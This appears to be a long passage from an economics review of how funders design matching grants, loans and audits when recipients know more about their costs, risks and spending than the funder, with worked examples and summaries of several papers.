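A funder can also separate recipients by attaching conditions to something other than spending on the service. *Optimal regional redistribution under asymmetric information* (Bordignon, Manasse and Tabellini, 2001) models two regional governments that know more about their tax bases than the centre, which wants to redistribute between them. With full information, the centre would move a fixed sum from the rich region to the poor one. When it cannot tell which region is rich, it has to distort the poor region's tax rate.

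The discussion-paper version, *Optimal Regional Redistribution Under Asymmetric Information*, considers a centre that may be unable to observe a region's tax base, its effort to collect taxes, or both. If only effort is hidden, the best rule is still a fixed transfer, which does not discourage tax collection because a region of known wealth cannot enlarge the transfer by collecting less. The problem arises when the centre cannot tell whether low revenue reflects a small tax base or low effort. In the cases other than hidden effort alone, the centre takes a fixed sum from the rich region, pays the poor one a premium for fiscal effort, and redistributes less than it would with full information.

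Borrowing limits can also separate recipients by type. Huber and Runkel (2005), in *Interregional Redistribution and Budget Institutions under Asymmetric Information*, model regions that differ in how much they care about the future. Fixed taxes and transfers are enough only if the centre knows each region's type. Otherwise, the centre can reach the best available outcome by also limiting borrowing by the regions that receive transfers. The limit makes recipients spend less now and more later, which deters other regions from posing as recipients if the regions tempted to do so are the ones most eager to spend now.

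Huber and Runkel also estimate that, among the 50 US states, the average state with below-average income has an 81 percent chance of having a strict balanced-budget rule, compared with 33 percent for the average state with above-average income. Federal taxes and transfers favour poorer states, so this pattern matches the model's prediction. However, the rules are in the states' own statutes and constitutions, and the correlation does not show that the federal government demanded them in return for money.

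Herold's *Intergovernmental grants and financial autonomy under asymmetric information* studies grants that relieve local governments of excessive debt. The centre can separate the types of government by forcing those that receive grants to borrow too much, or by imposing tax rates that are too high. Either condition harms the intended recipient, and is useful only because it would do more harm to a government of the other type that took the grant.

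Laffont and Martimort (2005), in *The design of transnational public good mechanisms for developing countries*, consider an international agency that asks two countries to pay for a shared project, such as a power grid. To stop the countries from understating their benefits, the agency cancels some projects that would have been worth building, so a country that reports low benefits risks losing the project. The agency must cancel projects more often when the countries set the prices their users pay than when it sets those prices itself, because it can then use them to help discourage false reports.

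### Letting recipients choose how much of the cost to bear

Unlike A and B, many recipients can reduce their unit costs by comparing suppliers, supervising the work or refusing to give contracts to officials' relatives. *Sharing Budgetary Austerity under Free Mobility and Asymmetric Information* (Breuillé and Gary-Bobo, 2005) adapts a 1986 model of regulation by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole to this situation. A local government's unit cost is its cost type minus its effort to save money. The centre observes the unit cost but not the type or the effort, so an efficient local government can pose as an inefficient one by making little effort.

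The standard remedy is a menu of cost-sharing contracts. In another invented example, a funder has decided to pay for one embankment in each of many villages. If a village makes no effort to save money, its embankment will cost θ thousand dollars, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 120. Only the village knows its θ. The village can reduce the cost by e thousand dollars, but the time and trouble of doing so are equivalent to losing e²/40 thousand dollars. Saving $10,000 takes effort equivalent to a loss of $2,500, and saving $20,000 takes effort equivalent to a loss of $10,000.

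If the funder reimburses the whole bill, no village makes an effort and the average embankment costs $110,000. If the funder knew θ, it could offer each village a fixed price. The village would keep any savings, so it would cut costs until saving another dollar took more than a dollar's worth of effort, which happens once it has saved $20,000. The funder would then pay $100,000 on average, made up of the reduced cost of $90,000 and $10,000 to compensate the village for its effort.

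A funder that does not know θ can let each village choose the funder's share, s, and pay

s·c + 120(1 − s) − 20(1 − s)²,

where c is the final cost in thousands of dollars. The first term is a match and the rest is a fixed fee, which rises as the funder's share falls. A village that chooses s keeps 1 − s of each dollar it saves, so it makes savings of 20(1 − s). Taking this into account, the best choice for a village of type θ is s = (θ − 100)/20. The table shows the results for four villages, with money in thousands of dollars.

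| Cost type (θ) | Funder's share chosen (s) | Fixed fee | Final cost | Total payment | Information rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 10 |
| 105 | 1/4 | 78.75 | 90 | 101.25 | 5.6 |
| 110 | 1/2 | 55 | 100 | 105 | 2.5 |
| 120 | 1 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 0 |

The villages with the lowest costs choose to bear a larger share of them. A village that expects a small bill gives up little by accepting a smaller share from the funder, and it gets a larger fee in return. A village that expects a large bill would lose by choosing the same contract. For example, if the village with θ = 110 took the fixed price of $100,000, its rent would fall from $2,500 to zero.

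The funder can now infer θ exactly from the share a village requests. To get this information, it still has to pay rents and accept weaker efforts to save money in villages with higher costs. The average payment is about $106,700, which is $3,300 less than under full reimbursement. Knowing θ in advance would have saved $10,000.

Suppose the funder instead offers only two contracts, a fixed price of $100,000 or full reimbursement. Villages with θ below 110 take the fixed price and the others ask for reimbursement, so the average payment is $107,500. This simpler menu achieves three quarters of the saving from the full menu, although it reveals only whether a village's cost type is above or below 110. The three-quarters figure depends on the example's assumptions, particularly that all cost types in the range are equally likely. Still, a funder may not need very precise information about each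 recipient to save a good deal of money.

In Breuillé and Gary-Bobo's model, every local government except the least efficient one also earns an information rent, which is larger for those with lower costs. Hidden information reduces the average production of public goods and widens the differences between places. In the village example, the lowest-cost village makes the same effort as it would with full information, just as A spends the same $16 million under the menu for A and B. But in Breuillé and Gary-Bobo's model, citizens can move to places with better services or lower taxes, and the grant scheme distorts the decisions of even the most efficient local government.

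Breuillé and Gary-Bobo also summarise several models with other kinds of hidden information. Richard Cornes and Emilson Silva model local governments that differ in the cost of public goods and make unobserved efforts to reduce it. They find that both the effort and the amount provided are distorted. Ben Lockwood studies insurance between regions whose public goods also benefit their neighbours. The centre may then want a region to provide too much or too little, depending on the shock that hit it. Helmuth Cremer, Maurice Marchand and Pierre Pestieau consider regions that differ in both income and their taste for public goods. When the centre can observe neither, it can redistribute less.

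### When the funder uses what it has learned

The analysis so far assumes that the funder keeps to its terms after recipients choose, but this is difficult when a grant comes up for renewal every year.

Suppose the funder in the worked example offers its menu this year and will set new terms next year. If A takes the large grant, it reveals its low cost, so next year the funder will offer it the $4 million that a fully informed funder would pay, and A will lose its rent of $0.25 million. If A instead takes the small grant and spends exactly $2.25 million, as B would, it gains nothing in the first year because it is doing less work than it would like. But the funder now believes that A is B, and next year it offers A $1 million for spending at least $4 million. A would have spent that anyway, so it gains $1 million.

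Over the two years, A gains $1 million by hiding its cost and only $0.25 million by revealing it. To get A to reveal its cost, the funder would have to raise the first year's large grant from $4.25 million to $5 million. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A recipient that expects the funder to use its good results against it later will avoid producing good results now.

*Earmarked Grants and Accountability in Government* suggests that governments may use matching grants when a programme is new and they know little about local needs. Once they have a record of spending, they can replace the match with a block grant based on it. Canada introduced open-ended matching for provincial health spending in 1966 and converted it to a block grant in 1977. Such a switch is a sensible use of the spending record if the provinces did not expect it. If they did, they had a reason to spend more during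 the matching years to get a larger block grant.

Some central governments cannot commit to any terms in advance. *On the Economics of Ex-Post Transfers in a Federal State* models grants that arrive after local governments have set their policies. The prospect of these grants distorts local decisions about public goods. If the centre also cannot observe the relevant local facts, local governments tend to rely on larger grants instead of raising their own taxes.

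Canada's later experience shows how hard it can be for a government to keep even a simple promise about grants. In 1995 the federal government combined its grants for health and social services into one block grant, partly to make future payments predictable. It then repeatedly announced stable or falling transfers in its budgets, only to replace them with higher figures. According to *Earmarked Grants and Accountability in Government*, annual transfers rose from 11.1 billion to 28.1 billion Canadian dollars between 1997 and 2004. Provincial health spending rose by 28.8 billion over the same period, so the federal government paid for about 59 percent of the increase.

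The paper concludes that the block grant worked much like the one-for-one match that Canada had given up. The federal government had larger surpluses than it had forecast in those years, so it might have been more generous even if the provinces had spent less. But a province watching these budgets had little reason to believe that the federal government would stick to a fixed sum, and a menu of grants works only if recipients believe its terms.

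### What the funder must know in advance

The funder needs to know how common recipients like A are, but not which recipient is A. If a fraction p of recipients are like A, the best small grant is (1 − p)² million dollars for spending at least (2 − p)² million. The large grant is $4 million more than the small one. The table gives the best menu for three values of p, in millions of dollars.

| Fraction like A (p) | Small grant | Spending required for it | Large grant, for spending at least 16 |
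|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 3.61 | 4.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 4.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.21 | 4.01 |

When low-cost recipients are rare, the funder can afford to pay them a generous rent to get more work out of high-cost recipients like B. That rent becomes expensive if low-cost recipients are common, and the funder then settles for very little work from recipients like B.

An error about p reduces the funder's payoff only slightly here. If nine in ten recipients are like A but the funder uses the menu for even odds, its average payoff is 10.85 instead of 11.01. That is still slightly less than the 11 it would get by offering only the large grant of $4 million and ignoring B.

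An error about the costs themselves can do much more damage. Suppose A's unit cost is 1.1 instead of 1. With the menu for even odds, the large grant now gives A a net benefit of 3.51 and the small one 3.89, so A takes the small grant and spends what it would have spent with no grant. This 10 percent error lowers the funder's payoff from this recipient to about 7, from 11.75. The loss is large because the best menu pays A only just enough to choose the large grant, so a slightly higher cost changes its choice.

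The funder can protect itself by raising the large grant to about $4.63 million, which would be enough for a recipient with a unit cost of 1.1. If A's cost is actually 1, the funder will have paid about $0.38 million more than it needed to. A funder with only a rough idea of its recipients' costs will have to include such a margin in every grant on the menu, or learn about those costs by having recipients bid for the money.

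## Whether a recipient's own contribution shows how risky or good its project is

Funders often argue that an applicant willing to spend its own money must believe in its project. This argument doesn't apply to the worked example with A, B and C, because the work there always succeeds. But many grants pay for projects that may fail, and the applicant usually knows the chance of success better than the funder does.

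Suppose a project costs $1 million. It succeeds with probability p and then returns R million dollars to its owner. If it fails, it returns nothing. The owner puts up a share k of the cost and the funder lends the rest at an interest rate i, which the owner repays only if the project succeeds. The owner applies if

p(R − (1 − k)(1 + i)) ≥ k.

The left side is what the owner expects to keep after repaying the loan, and the right side is what the owner contributes. A grant is a loan with an interest rate of minus 100 percent, because the owner repays nothing. The condition for a grant is therefore pR ≥ k, where k = 1 − s is the recipient's share under a match.

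If success is worth twice the project's cost (R = 2), the owner applies for a one-for-one match when its chance of success is at least 25 percent. Without a grant it would need a chance of 50 percent, and with a three-for-one match 12.5 percent is enough. So the contribution rules out the worst projects, but it rules out fewer of them as the match gets more generous. The funder also learns little about the odds unless it knows the prize. If success would bring the owner $10 million, it will put up half a million at a chance of 5 percent. The funder learns only that the chance of success times the prize, pR, is at least the owner's contribution, k, so it can't tell a good chance from a large prize, much as it can't tell stake from cost.

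### Funding the middle of the range

Some applicants are confident enough in their projects to go ahead without a grant. Lach, Neeman and Schankerman (2021) start from this problem in *Government Financing of R&D*, which studies a government that lends to start-ups whose research would also benefit outsiders. Private investors will fund the projects most likely to succeed, and the least likely ones are not worth funding at all. The government should therefore fund the projects in between.

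Suppose that success is worth another $2.5 million to outsiders, and that each dollar of public money costs society $1.25 because taxes do some damage. Private investors know each project's chance of success and fund any project that breaks even, which requires a chance of at least 50 percent. If the government pays the $1 million instead and collects the $2 million when the project succeeds, its outlay costs society $1.25 million. Success brings $2.5 million to outsiders, and the $2 million collected saves society $2.5 million in taxation, so the project is worth funding if its chance is at least 25 percent. The government should therefore fund projects with chances between 25 and 50 percent, which private investors would turn down.

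The table shows which owners would accept three different offers.

| Offer | Owner's share | Interest rate | Chance of success among applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-for-one match | 50% | none, nothing to repay | 25% and above |
| Interest-free loan for half the cost | 50% | 0% | 33% and above |
| Loan for nearly all the cost | 4.8% | 90% | 25% to 53% |

The match happens to exclude the right low-probability projects, but it also attracts every project that private investors would have funded. If all chances of success were equally common, two thirds of the applicants would have gone ahead anyway. Asking for a larger contribution doesn't help, because if recipients had to pay 75 percent of the cost, the government would lose the projects with chances between 25 and 37.5 percent and keep all the ones that don't need the match.

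The loan's high interest rate discourages owners who can get better terms from private investors. After a success, the owner repays about $1.81 million of the $2 million. An owner with a 60 percent chance of success expects to gain about $67,000 from the loan and $200,000 from private investors, so it chooses the investors. An owner with a 40 percent chance has no private offer and takes the loan, for an expected gain of $29,000. An owner with a 20 percent chance doesn't take the loan, because the small contribution it would have to make leaves it with an expected loss of nearly $10,000.

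Lach and colleagues show that the government can get as close as it likes to the outcome it would choose if it knew every project's chance of success. It does this by raising the interest rate until interest takes nearly all of the project's profit, and by lowering the owner's contribution to nearly zero. They call this the zero-liability contract because the owner loses almost nothing if the project fails. The contribution can't be exactly zero, because owners of hopeless projects would then lose nothing by applying.

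The result depends heavily on the model's private investors, who know each project's chance of success. An owner can use private or government money but not both. If investors knew as little as the government, an owner with a 90 percent chance might get no private offer and would take the expensive government loan too. The government must also be able to collect a return. A village embankment earns no revenue even if it holds, so a funder cannot charge high interest on its success and may have little besides the village's own contribution to judge the project by.

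Lach and colleagues also consider a government that doesn't know R, the project's return. Two owners with the same chance of success but different returns will always agree on which of two loans is better, because each keeps R minus the repayment, and the difference between the loans doesn't depend on R. A menu of loans therefore cannot reveal which owner has the higher return.

### When the funder cannot see effort

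The zero-liability contract can give an owner too little reason to finish the project. Suppose the owner with a 40 percent chance of success can skip the last stage of development and keep the $300,000 meant for it, which halves that chance. Under the expensive loan, the owner keeps only $190,000 of the return if the project succeeds, so finishing raises its expected earnings by 20 percent of $190,000, or $38,000. That is less than the $300,000 it keeps by skipping the last stage, so it skips it. With a one-for-one match, the owner keeps the whole $2 million return, so finishing raises its expected earnings by $400,000 and it does the work.

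When effort is hidden, the best policy in the model has at most two contracts. One is a zero-liability contract that pays for partial development of projects nobody would otherwise attempt. The other has a lower interest rate and requires the owner to contribute as much as it can afford. Under a fairly mild condition on the owner's funds and the cost of the first stage, the government should offer only one of them.

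Here too the owner makes a large contribution, but for a different reason from the one funders usually give. The government wants to recover as much of its money as possible, but any repayment after a success weakens the owner's reason to work for that success. Charging the owner at the start avoids this problem because the money is gone whether or not the project succeeds. The contribution is still poor evidence about the project, since this contract also attracts owners who would have gone ahead alone with partial effort and who still make only partial effort under the contract.

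Lach and colleagues simulated the model for 20 combinations of outside benefits and costs of public money, assuming that private investors' advice raises the chance of success by 12 percent. The zero-liability contract was best in 17 of them. Compared with leaving everything to private investors, it raised welfare in the research sector by less than 1 percent when the social return was 1.1 times the private return, and by about 30 percent when it was three times the private return. In the other three combinations, which had large outside benefits and fairly cheap public money, the best contract was a grant with the largest contribution the owner could afford, in effect a matching grant. It raised welfare by between 53 and 87 percent.

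Ordinary schemes did much worse in most cases. When the social return was twice the private return, the best loan produced a net gain of $1.60 to $2.70 per dollar of cost, depending on the cost of public money. A grant with the same maximum contribution produced between a gain of 1 cent and a loss of 37 cents, and an interest-free loan always produced a loss. A subsidy to private venture capital firms gained between 35 cents and $1.16. Lach and colleagues call the simulations illustrative, and the figures depend on the assumption that venture capitalists can see the risks. They suspect that governments still prefer safe projects because successes help to defend a budget, while the cost of funding projects that would have gone ahead anyway stays hidden.

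### When an early contribution is a signal

An owner can also put up money before a funder makes any offer, hoping to show that the project is good. As with degrees in Spence's model, this works only if the signal is a bigger sacrifice for those with something to hide. Owners of good projects are more likely to get their money back, so each dollar they put up has a lower expected cost.

Suppose good projects succeed 60 percent of the time and bad ones 20 percent, and success returns $2 million. Each project costs $1 million, and a funder will pay whatever the owner doesn't for any project it believes is good. The owner of a bad project expects a return of $400,000, so it won't contribute more than that. The owner of a good project expects $1.2 million, so it would be willing to contribute slightly more than $400,000, which would show the funder that its project is good. Starting work before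 any funder has appeared is even stronger evidence, because the owner risks being left with a half-finished project.

Funders' beliefs can make the signal needlessly expensive. If funders trust only owners who put up $900,000, owners of good projects will put up that much, even though half would be enough to show that their projects are good. Similarly, in Spence's model, employers may demand more education than they need to tell workers apart.

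Leland and Pyle (1977), in *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation*, apply the idea to an entrepreneur who sells shares in a project that investors cannot judge. The entrepreneur keeps a fraction α of the shares, and investors infer the project's expected return from α. Keeping more raises the price of the shares he sells, but it also ties more of his wealth to a single project. He stops where one more share kept would cost him as much in extra risk as it adds to the price of the rest. In their worked example, a stake of α then shows that the expected return exceeds the break-even level by

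γZ[−ln(1 − α) − α],

where γ is the entrepreneur's aversion to risk and Z is the part of the project's risk that is unrelated to the wider market. If γZ is $1 million, a stake of 20 percent indicates an excess return of $23,000, a stake of 50 percent indicates $193,000, and a stake of 80 percent indicates $809,000.

To signal quality, entrepreneurs hold more of their own projects than they would if they could prove it directly. But the same projects go ahead as would if investors could see how good each one was. Without a signal, owners of poor projects could sell them at the average price, and the market might collapse.

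To infer a project's excess return from the entrepreneur's stake, however, investors have to know γ, the entrepreneur's aversion to risk. If the first entrepreneur keeps 50 percent of a project, one who is half as averse to risk would keep 64 percent of the same project. Investors who didn't know about this difference would estimate the excess return at $386,000, twice its true value. Rich people usually worry less about losing a given sum, so investors who ignore differences in wealth will tend to overrate rich entrepreneurs' projects.

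A more basic problem is that poor owners may be unable to raise the contribution. Leland and Pyle set this aside by assuming that the entrepreneur can borrow at the same interest rate as a borrower certain to repay, which they think is reasonable if entrepreneurs have substantial wealth. In the earlier example, suppose that a funder faces ten good projects and ten bad ones, and that the owners of five good ones cannot raise $400,000. Everyone who contributes still has a good project, but so do a third of those who don't. A funder that treats everyone who doesn't contribute as having a bad project will reject those five good ones.

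Reducing the required sum to $100,000 would let in the five poor owners, but also the owners of all ten bad projects. Adjusting the sum to each owner's wealth can also let in bad projects. If someone with a bad project has only $100,000, staking all of it for an expected return of $400,000 is still attractive, unless the owner fears ruin enough to refuse. And if one of the bad projects would return $6 million instead of $2 million, its owner would be willing to contribute $1 million, so even a large contribution would no longer prove that a project is likely to succeed.

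### What other people learn from the match

A match can also inform other contributors, who may treat it as the funder's endorsement, as some of the mailings discussed earlier suggested. Karlan and List (2020) tested this in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations* by holding the match rate fixed and varying the funder's name.

The researchers worked with TechnoServe, a charity that helps people in poor countries build businesses and farms. In December 2009 it sent letters to 61,466 people in the United States who had given to other charities but never to TechnoServe. Every letter offered a match of two dollars for each dollar given. Half of the letters named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as the source of the matching money, and the other half mentioned an anonymous donor. Over the next three months, 1.06 percent of the people who saw the foundation's name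 gave, compared with 0.84 percent of the others. Gifts averaged 44 cents per letter with the name and 31 cents without it. The price of giving was the same in both groups, so it cannot explain the difference.

People may have trusted the foundation's judgement or just noticed a famous name. Karlan and List found some evidence for trust in the mailing lists. Naming the foundation raised the response rate by about 0.5 percentage points among people who had given to either of two anti-poverty charities the foundation had supported. Among everyone else, the rise was only 0.1 points and not statistically significant. In a separate national survey, 43 percent of donors to international poverty charities said they could name causes the foundation supports, compared with 28 percent of other people. But the experimenters could not randomly assign past donations, so the two groups may have differed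 in other ways.

Karlan and List also asked a national sample to rate TechnoServe's quality after reading a short description. Mentioning that the foundation was a major donor raised the share who called the charity very good or excellent by about 7 percentage points, from 27 percent, but did not change the average rating on a five-point scale. The increase came mainly from respondents who had not been told that the foundation researched the charity before giving, and Karlan and List acknowledge that this weakens the result. They don't rule out celebrity or simple attention as explanations.

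A second mailing, to 51,971 earlier TechnoServe donors, compared the foundation's match with no match. The match raised the share who gave within three months from 0.47 to 0.86 percent and left the average gift about the same size. From the fourth month to the sixteenth, people who had received the offer were still about twice as likely to give as those who hadn't. This is easier to explain by a lasting belief that the charity is good than by a temporary discount. But the match changed both the price of giving and the endorsement, so this comparison can't separate their effects, unlike the earlier mailings, which mentioned a major donor in every letter.

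This reverse signal helps recipients raise money, but it makes their contributions less informative to the funder. Suppose a foundation matches gifts to a charity and then treats those gifts as independent evidence that the charity is worth supporting. If some donors knew nothing about the charity except that the foundation was interested in it, the foundation is counting its own opinion twice. The same double counting can happen when an applicant's "own" contribution comes from partners or local investors who joined after the funder announced its support.

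### Whether contributors find out for themselves

Contributions would be better evidence if the contributors had looked into the project first. In *(Un)Informed charitable giving* (Krasteva and Yildirim, 2013), each donor can pay to find out how much a project is worth to her before deciding what to give. The project's cost is uncertain, and donors get their money back if the total falls short. A match gives donors more reason to find out what the project is worth to them, and a fixed grant gives them less.

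A simplified example with one donor shows why. She thinks the project is equally likely to be worth $400,000 or nothing to her. Its cost is equally likely to be anything between zero and $1 million, so each $100,000 raised adds 10 percentage points to the chance that it goes ahead. If she knows the project is worth $400,000, her best gift is $200,000, which gives her a one-in-five chance of gaining $200,000. If she knows it is worth nothing, she gives nothing. Her average gain across the two cases is $20,000. If she doesn't know the project's worth, she gives $100,000 and her average gain is $10,000. She would therefore pay up to $10,000, the difference between the two averages, to find out.

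With a one-for-one match, each gift raises the chance of success by twice as much. The donor's average gain doubles both with and without the information, so the information is now worth $20,000 to her. If the funder instead gives the project a fixed $200,000, the donor will give at most $100,000, and nothing unless she knows the project is valuable to her. Her average gain is then $45,000 with the information and $40,000 without it, so she would pay only $5,000 for it. If research costs $15,000, she does it only under the match.

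With many donors, free-riding makes the problem worse, because people who plan to give little have little reason to investigate. In one of Krasteva and Yildirim's numerical examples, all donors investigate when there are five of them, but only about 8 percent do when there are a hundred. A fixed grant can also reduce the total amount raised, including the grant. When there are 11 donors and some but not all of them investigate, each additional dollar of grant lowers the expected total by 10 cents.

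Krasteva and Yildirim assume that everyone already knows the charity's quality and that donors investigate only whether the project suits them. In practice, a match from a respected funder may encourage research by making each gift go further, but may also discourage it by letting donors rely on the funder's judgment. Karlan and List mention both possibilities but did not measure how much research their donors did. A funder that wants independent evidence might do better to match anonymously, which keeps the incentive to investigate while giving donors less reason to defer to the funder.

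### The risk of harming others

A contributor has reason to consider only the risks to itself, even if it is perfectly informed. In the model by Lach and colleagues, only the government cares about the benefits to outsiders, and it has its own estimate of them. The owner's choice of contract reveals something about whether the project will succeed, but nothing further about its effects on other people.

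In the first example in this section, an owner with a 60 percent chance of success and a one-for-one match expects to gain $700,000. Suppose the project may also cause $10 million of damage to its neighbours, and only the owner knows whether the chance of this is 2 percent or 10 percent. The expected damage is then $200,000 or $1 million, respectively. An owner who expects to pay for all of the damage will go ahead only with the safer project, so the funder can tell which kind of project it is by whether the owner contributes. But an owner who expects to pay for less than 70 percent of the damage will contribute in both cases, and the funder learns nothing about the danger.

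An owner may expect to pay little for damage its project causes because the law doesn't hold it responsible, because nobody could trace the damage, or because it doesn't have the money. If an owner can pay no more than $2 million, a 10 percent chance of disaster costs it only $200,000 on average, even if the law makes it liable for everything. A large contribution from a rich owner may therefore be better evidence that the project is safe, since the owner has more to lose in court, but it is weaker evidence that the project will succeed, since the owner can more easily afford to lose the money.

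A project that its recipient is confident in can even be more dangerous to others. For example, the embankment most certain to hold may also send the most water into the next village. A village that pays for half of it gives good evidence that it trusts the engineering. But if the village will never have to compensate its neighbours, its payment doesn't show that they will be safe.

Contributions towards precautions are even harder to interpret. Suppose a $200,000 barrier would prevent the $10 million damage, and a one-for-one match reduces the owner's cost to $100,000. An owner with a 10 percent chance of causing the damage, who expects to pay for 15 percent of it, would save $150,000 on average and so contributes. An owner with a 2 percent chance, who expects to pay for all of it, would save $200,000 on average and also contributes. A third owner, who has a 10 percent chance but expects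 to pay for only 5 percent, would save $50,000 on average and declines the match. The first owner is five times as likely to cause damage as the second, yet both contribute, and the third declines despite being as risky as the first.

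## How misreported spending undermines a matching grant

The menus for A and B work only if the funder can see what each recipient spends, but in practice the funder usually sees only a report. If a recipient can report the required spending without doing the work, and doing so costs it less than the work would, the funder may learn more from its choice of grant about its ability to misreport than about its costs.

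### Ways to inflate a claim

Consider again the village with a stake of $45,000, which turns down a one-for-one match for its $100,000 embankment if its council is honest.

Relabelling means reporting other expenses as spending that qualifies for the match. Suppose the council was going to repave the market square for $20,000 anyway, and it adds that bill to the embankment accounts. It reports $120,000 and receives $60,000, which lowers its own cost for the embankment to $40,000, so it builds the embankment. This may benefit people downstream. But the village appears to have paid $60,000 for flood protection, so the funder will overestimate the village's stake by at least a third.

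*Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies* (Bougheas and Worrall, 2001) mentions two American defence contractors accused of similar practices. In 1985 a grand jury indicted General Electric over exaggerated charges on employees' time cards for a nuclear warhead system. In 1989 the government recovered $200 million from Sundstrand after a court found that the company had mixed commercial costs with government costs.

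With cost padding, by contrast, the accounts are accurate. If the council overpays the mayor's cousin by $20,000, the village loses only $10,000 because the funder pays the other half.

Many funders also accept contributions in kind, such as volunteers' time or the use of a building. Suppose the embankment takes $80,000 in cash and $20,000 worth of residents' labour, and the council values the labour at $50,000. The reported total is then $130,000 and the grant is $65,000. The village contributes $15,000 in cash and $20,000 in labour, a total of $35,000 instead of the $50,000 it would have contributed if the council had valued the labour accurately.

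Money can also come back to the recipient as a donation. The council might pay a contractor $120,000 for the $100,000 job, and the contractor might donate $20,000 to the village sports hall. Such repayments are especially damaging when a funder treats a contribution as evidence of confidence in the project. An owner who expects a bad project to return $400,000 would not risk $900,000 on it, but might appear to if $600,000 were certain to come back.

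Fungibility doesn't require the recipient to misreport anything. The village with a stake of $120,000, which would have built its embankment anyway, reports its spending correctly and has $50,000 more for other purposes. An auditor who checks every receipt will find nothing wrong, because the funder was mistaken about what the village would have done without the grant.

One number, φ, is enough to compare the temptation of the first four practices. It is the cost to the recipient of adding one false dollar to its reported spending. Inflating the value of volunteers' time costs almost nothing, so φ is close to 0. If a contractor keeps 10 cents of each dollar it sends back, φ is 0.1. If an extra dollar for the mayor's cousin is worth 70 cents to the council, φ is 0.3. Bougheas and Worrall show that real waste and false accounting are equivalent in the sense that the recipient gives up something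 to make its costs look higher, although only real waste uses up labour and materials.

### What false dollars do to the menu

The best menu for A and B pays $4.25 million for spending at least $16 million, and $0.25 million for spending at least $2.25 million. Suppose A takes the large grant but really spends only y million dollars on the work. It has to make up the remaining 16 − y with false dollars, so its net benefit is

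4√y − y + 4.25 − φ(16 − y).

This is highest at y = 4/(1 − φ)², which equals 16 when φ is 0.5. A therefore stays honest only if φ is at least 0.5. At $16 million, the last dollar of real work is worth 50 cents to A, so it has a net cost of 50 cents. A will replace that dollar with a falsely reported one if doing so costs less.

For B and the small grant, the same calculation gives real spending of 1/(1 − φ)², which reaches the required $2.25 million when φ is one third. B is less tempted to misreport because the small grant raises its spending less above what it would choose for itself. The table shows what happens, in millions of dollars, as false dollars become cheaper.

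| Cost of a false dollar (φ) | A's real spending | A's false spending | Grant B takes | B's real spending | B's false spending | Funder's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 16 | 0 | small | 2.25 | 0 | 7.25 |
| 0.4 | 11.1 | 4.9 | small | 2.25 | 0 | 5.92 |
| 0.3 | 8.2 | 7.8 | small | 2.04 | 0.21 | 4.89 |
| 0.2 | 6.25 | 9.75 | large | 1.6 | 14.4 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 4 | 12 | large | 1 | 15 | 0.75 |

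At φ = 0.3, A does work worth $11.43 million to the funder and B does work worth $2.86 million. After subtracting the grants of $4.25 million and $0.25 million, the funder's average payoff is $4.89 million, less than the $5 million it would have had if it had made no grants.

At this point A reports $16 million and B reports $2.25 million, so the funder can still tell them apart and is wrong only about how much work each has done. But B can get another $4 million by adding $13.75 million of false spending to its report, and it gains from doing so once φ falls below 4/13.75, or about 0.29. Both recipients then report $16 million, so the funder can no longer tell from the reports which one has low costs, and its payoff drops at once by 2.

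When φ is zero, both recipients do only the work they would have done without a grant. That work is worth $8 million to the funder from one recipient and $2 million from the other. The funder pays each recipient $4.25 million, so its average net gain is $0.75 million per recipient.

Recipients may also differ in how easily they can lie. Suppose half of all recipients are like A and the rest are like B. Half of the Bs can fake a dollar of spending for 20 cents, while everyone else finds lying too expensive. The Bs who can lie cheaply join the As in claiming the large grant, so a third of the recipients who claim it have high costs. The other Bs take the small grant. A funder that treats a claim for the large grant as proof of low costs will therefore reward some recipients for being able to misreport their spending cheaply.

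A funder that knew φ could reduce the loss by requiring less spending. At φ = 0.3, it could offer $0.92 million for spending at least $8.16 million and $0.18 million for spending at least $2.04 million. Neither recipient would then gain by lying, and the average payoff would be 6.59. So most of the loss at φ = 0.3 comes from using a menu designed for honest reports. But the recipient also knows φ better than the funder does.

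### False claims under an open-ended match

An open-ended match creates a different problem because it has no threshold at which a recipient can stop. If the funder's share is one third, each falsely reported dollar brings the recipient 33 cents and costs φ. Neither A nor B makes false claims if φ is above one third, but if it is below, every additional false dollar is profitable and their claims have no limit.

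Real spending stays at $9 million for A and $2.25 million for B in either case, because the false dollars add to the real ones instead of replacing them. The simple match therefore does better than the menu for a narrow range of φ. At φ = 0.35, the simple match still gives the funder 5.63, while the menu gives only 5.40 because A replaces part of its work with false spending.

In general, an open-ended match is safe from misreporting only if φ, the recipient's cost per falsely reported dollar, is at least as large as the funder's share of spending. Under a three-for-one match, the funder pays 75% of spending, so a false dollar must cost the recipient at least 75 cents. More generous matches help recipients with small stakes but also make lying more profitable.

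A limit on the match stops the unlimited claims. Suppose the funder pays one third of reported spending up to $9 million, the amount A would spend if it reported honestly. This limit contains the funder's loss, but at φ = 0.3 both recipients report the same figure, $9 million, and collect $3 million each. A actually spends $8.16 million and B $2.04 million, so the funder's average payoff is 4.14.

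### How many audits honesty requires

Suppose that false dollars cost nothing to produce, but the funder audits a fraction π of all reports. An audit finds every false dollar in a report, and the recipient pays F dollars for each one, including any grant money it returns. A false dollar then costs the recipient πF on average, so πF replaces φ in the calculations above.

A reports honestly under the menu only if πF, the expected fine per false dollar, is at least 0.5, so with a fine of $2 per false dollar the funder must audit at least 25 percent of reports. With the same fine, auditing about 17 percent is enough to keep B honest under the small grant, or to keep any recipient honest under the open-ended match with a share of one third. If the funder audits 15 percent of reports, πF is 0.3 and the menu is again worth less than making no grants.

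Since deterrence here depends only on the fine multiplied by the audit rate, the funder could double the fine and halve the audits. This stops working when recipients cannot pay the fine. Suppose B has at most $5 million to lose. If it claims the large grant with $15 million of false spending, it owes a fine of $30 million but pays only $5 million. At an audit rate of 25 percent, its expected loss is $1.25 million, against a grant of $4.25 million. Raising the fine would not change this, so the funder would have to audit 85 percent of claims for the large grant. If B could pay less than $4.25 million, even a certain audit would not deter it.

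The funder can reduce the number of audits by rewarding recipients that pass them. It could cut the large grant to $2.5 million and pay another $3.5 million to any recipient that passes an audit. With an audit rate of 50 percent, A still gets $4.25 million on average. B would get $2.5 million from a false claim but pay an average penalty of $2.5 million, so it would gain nothing by lying.

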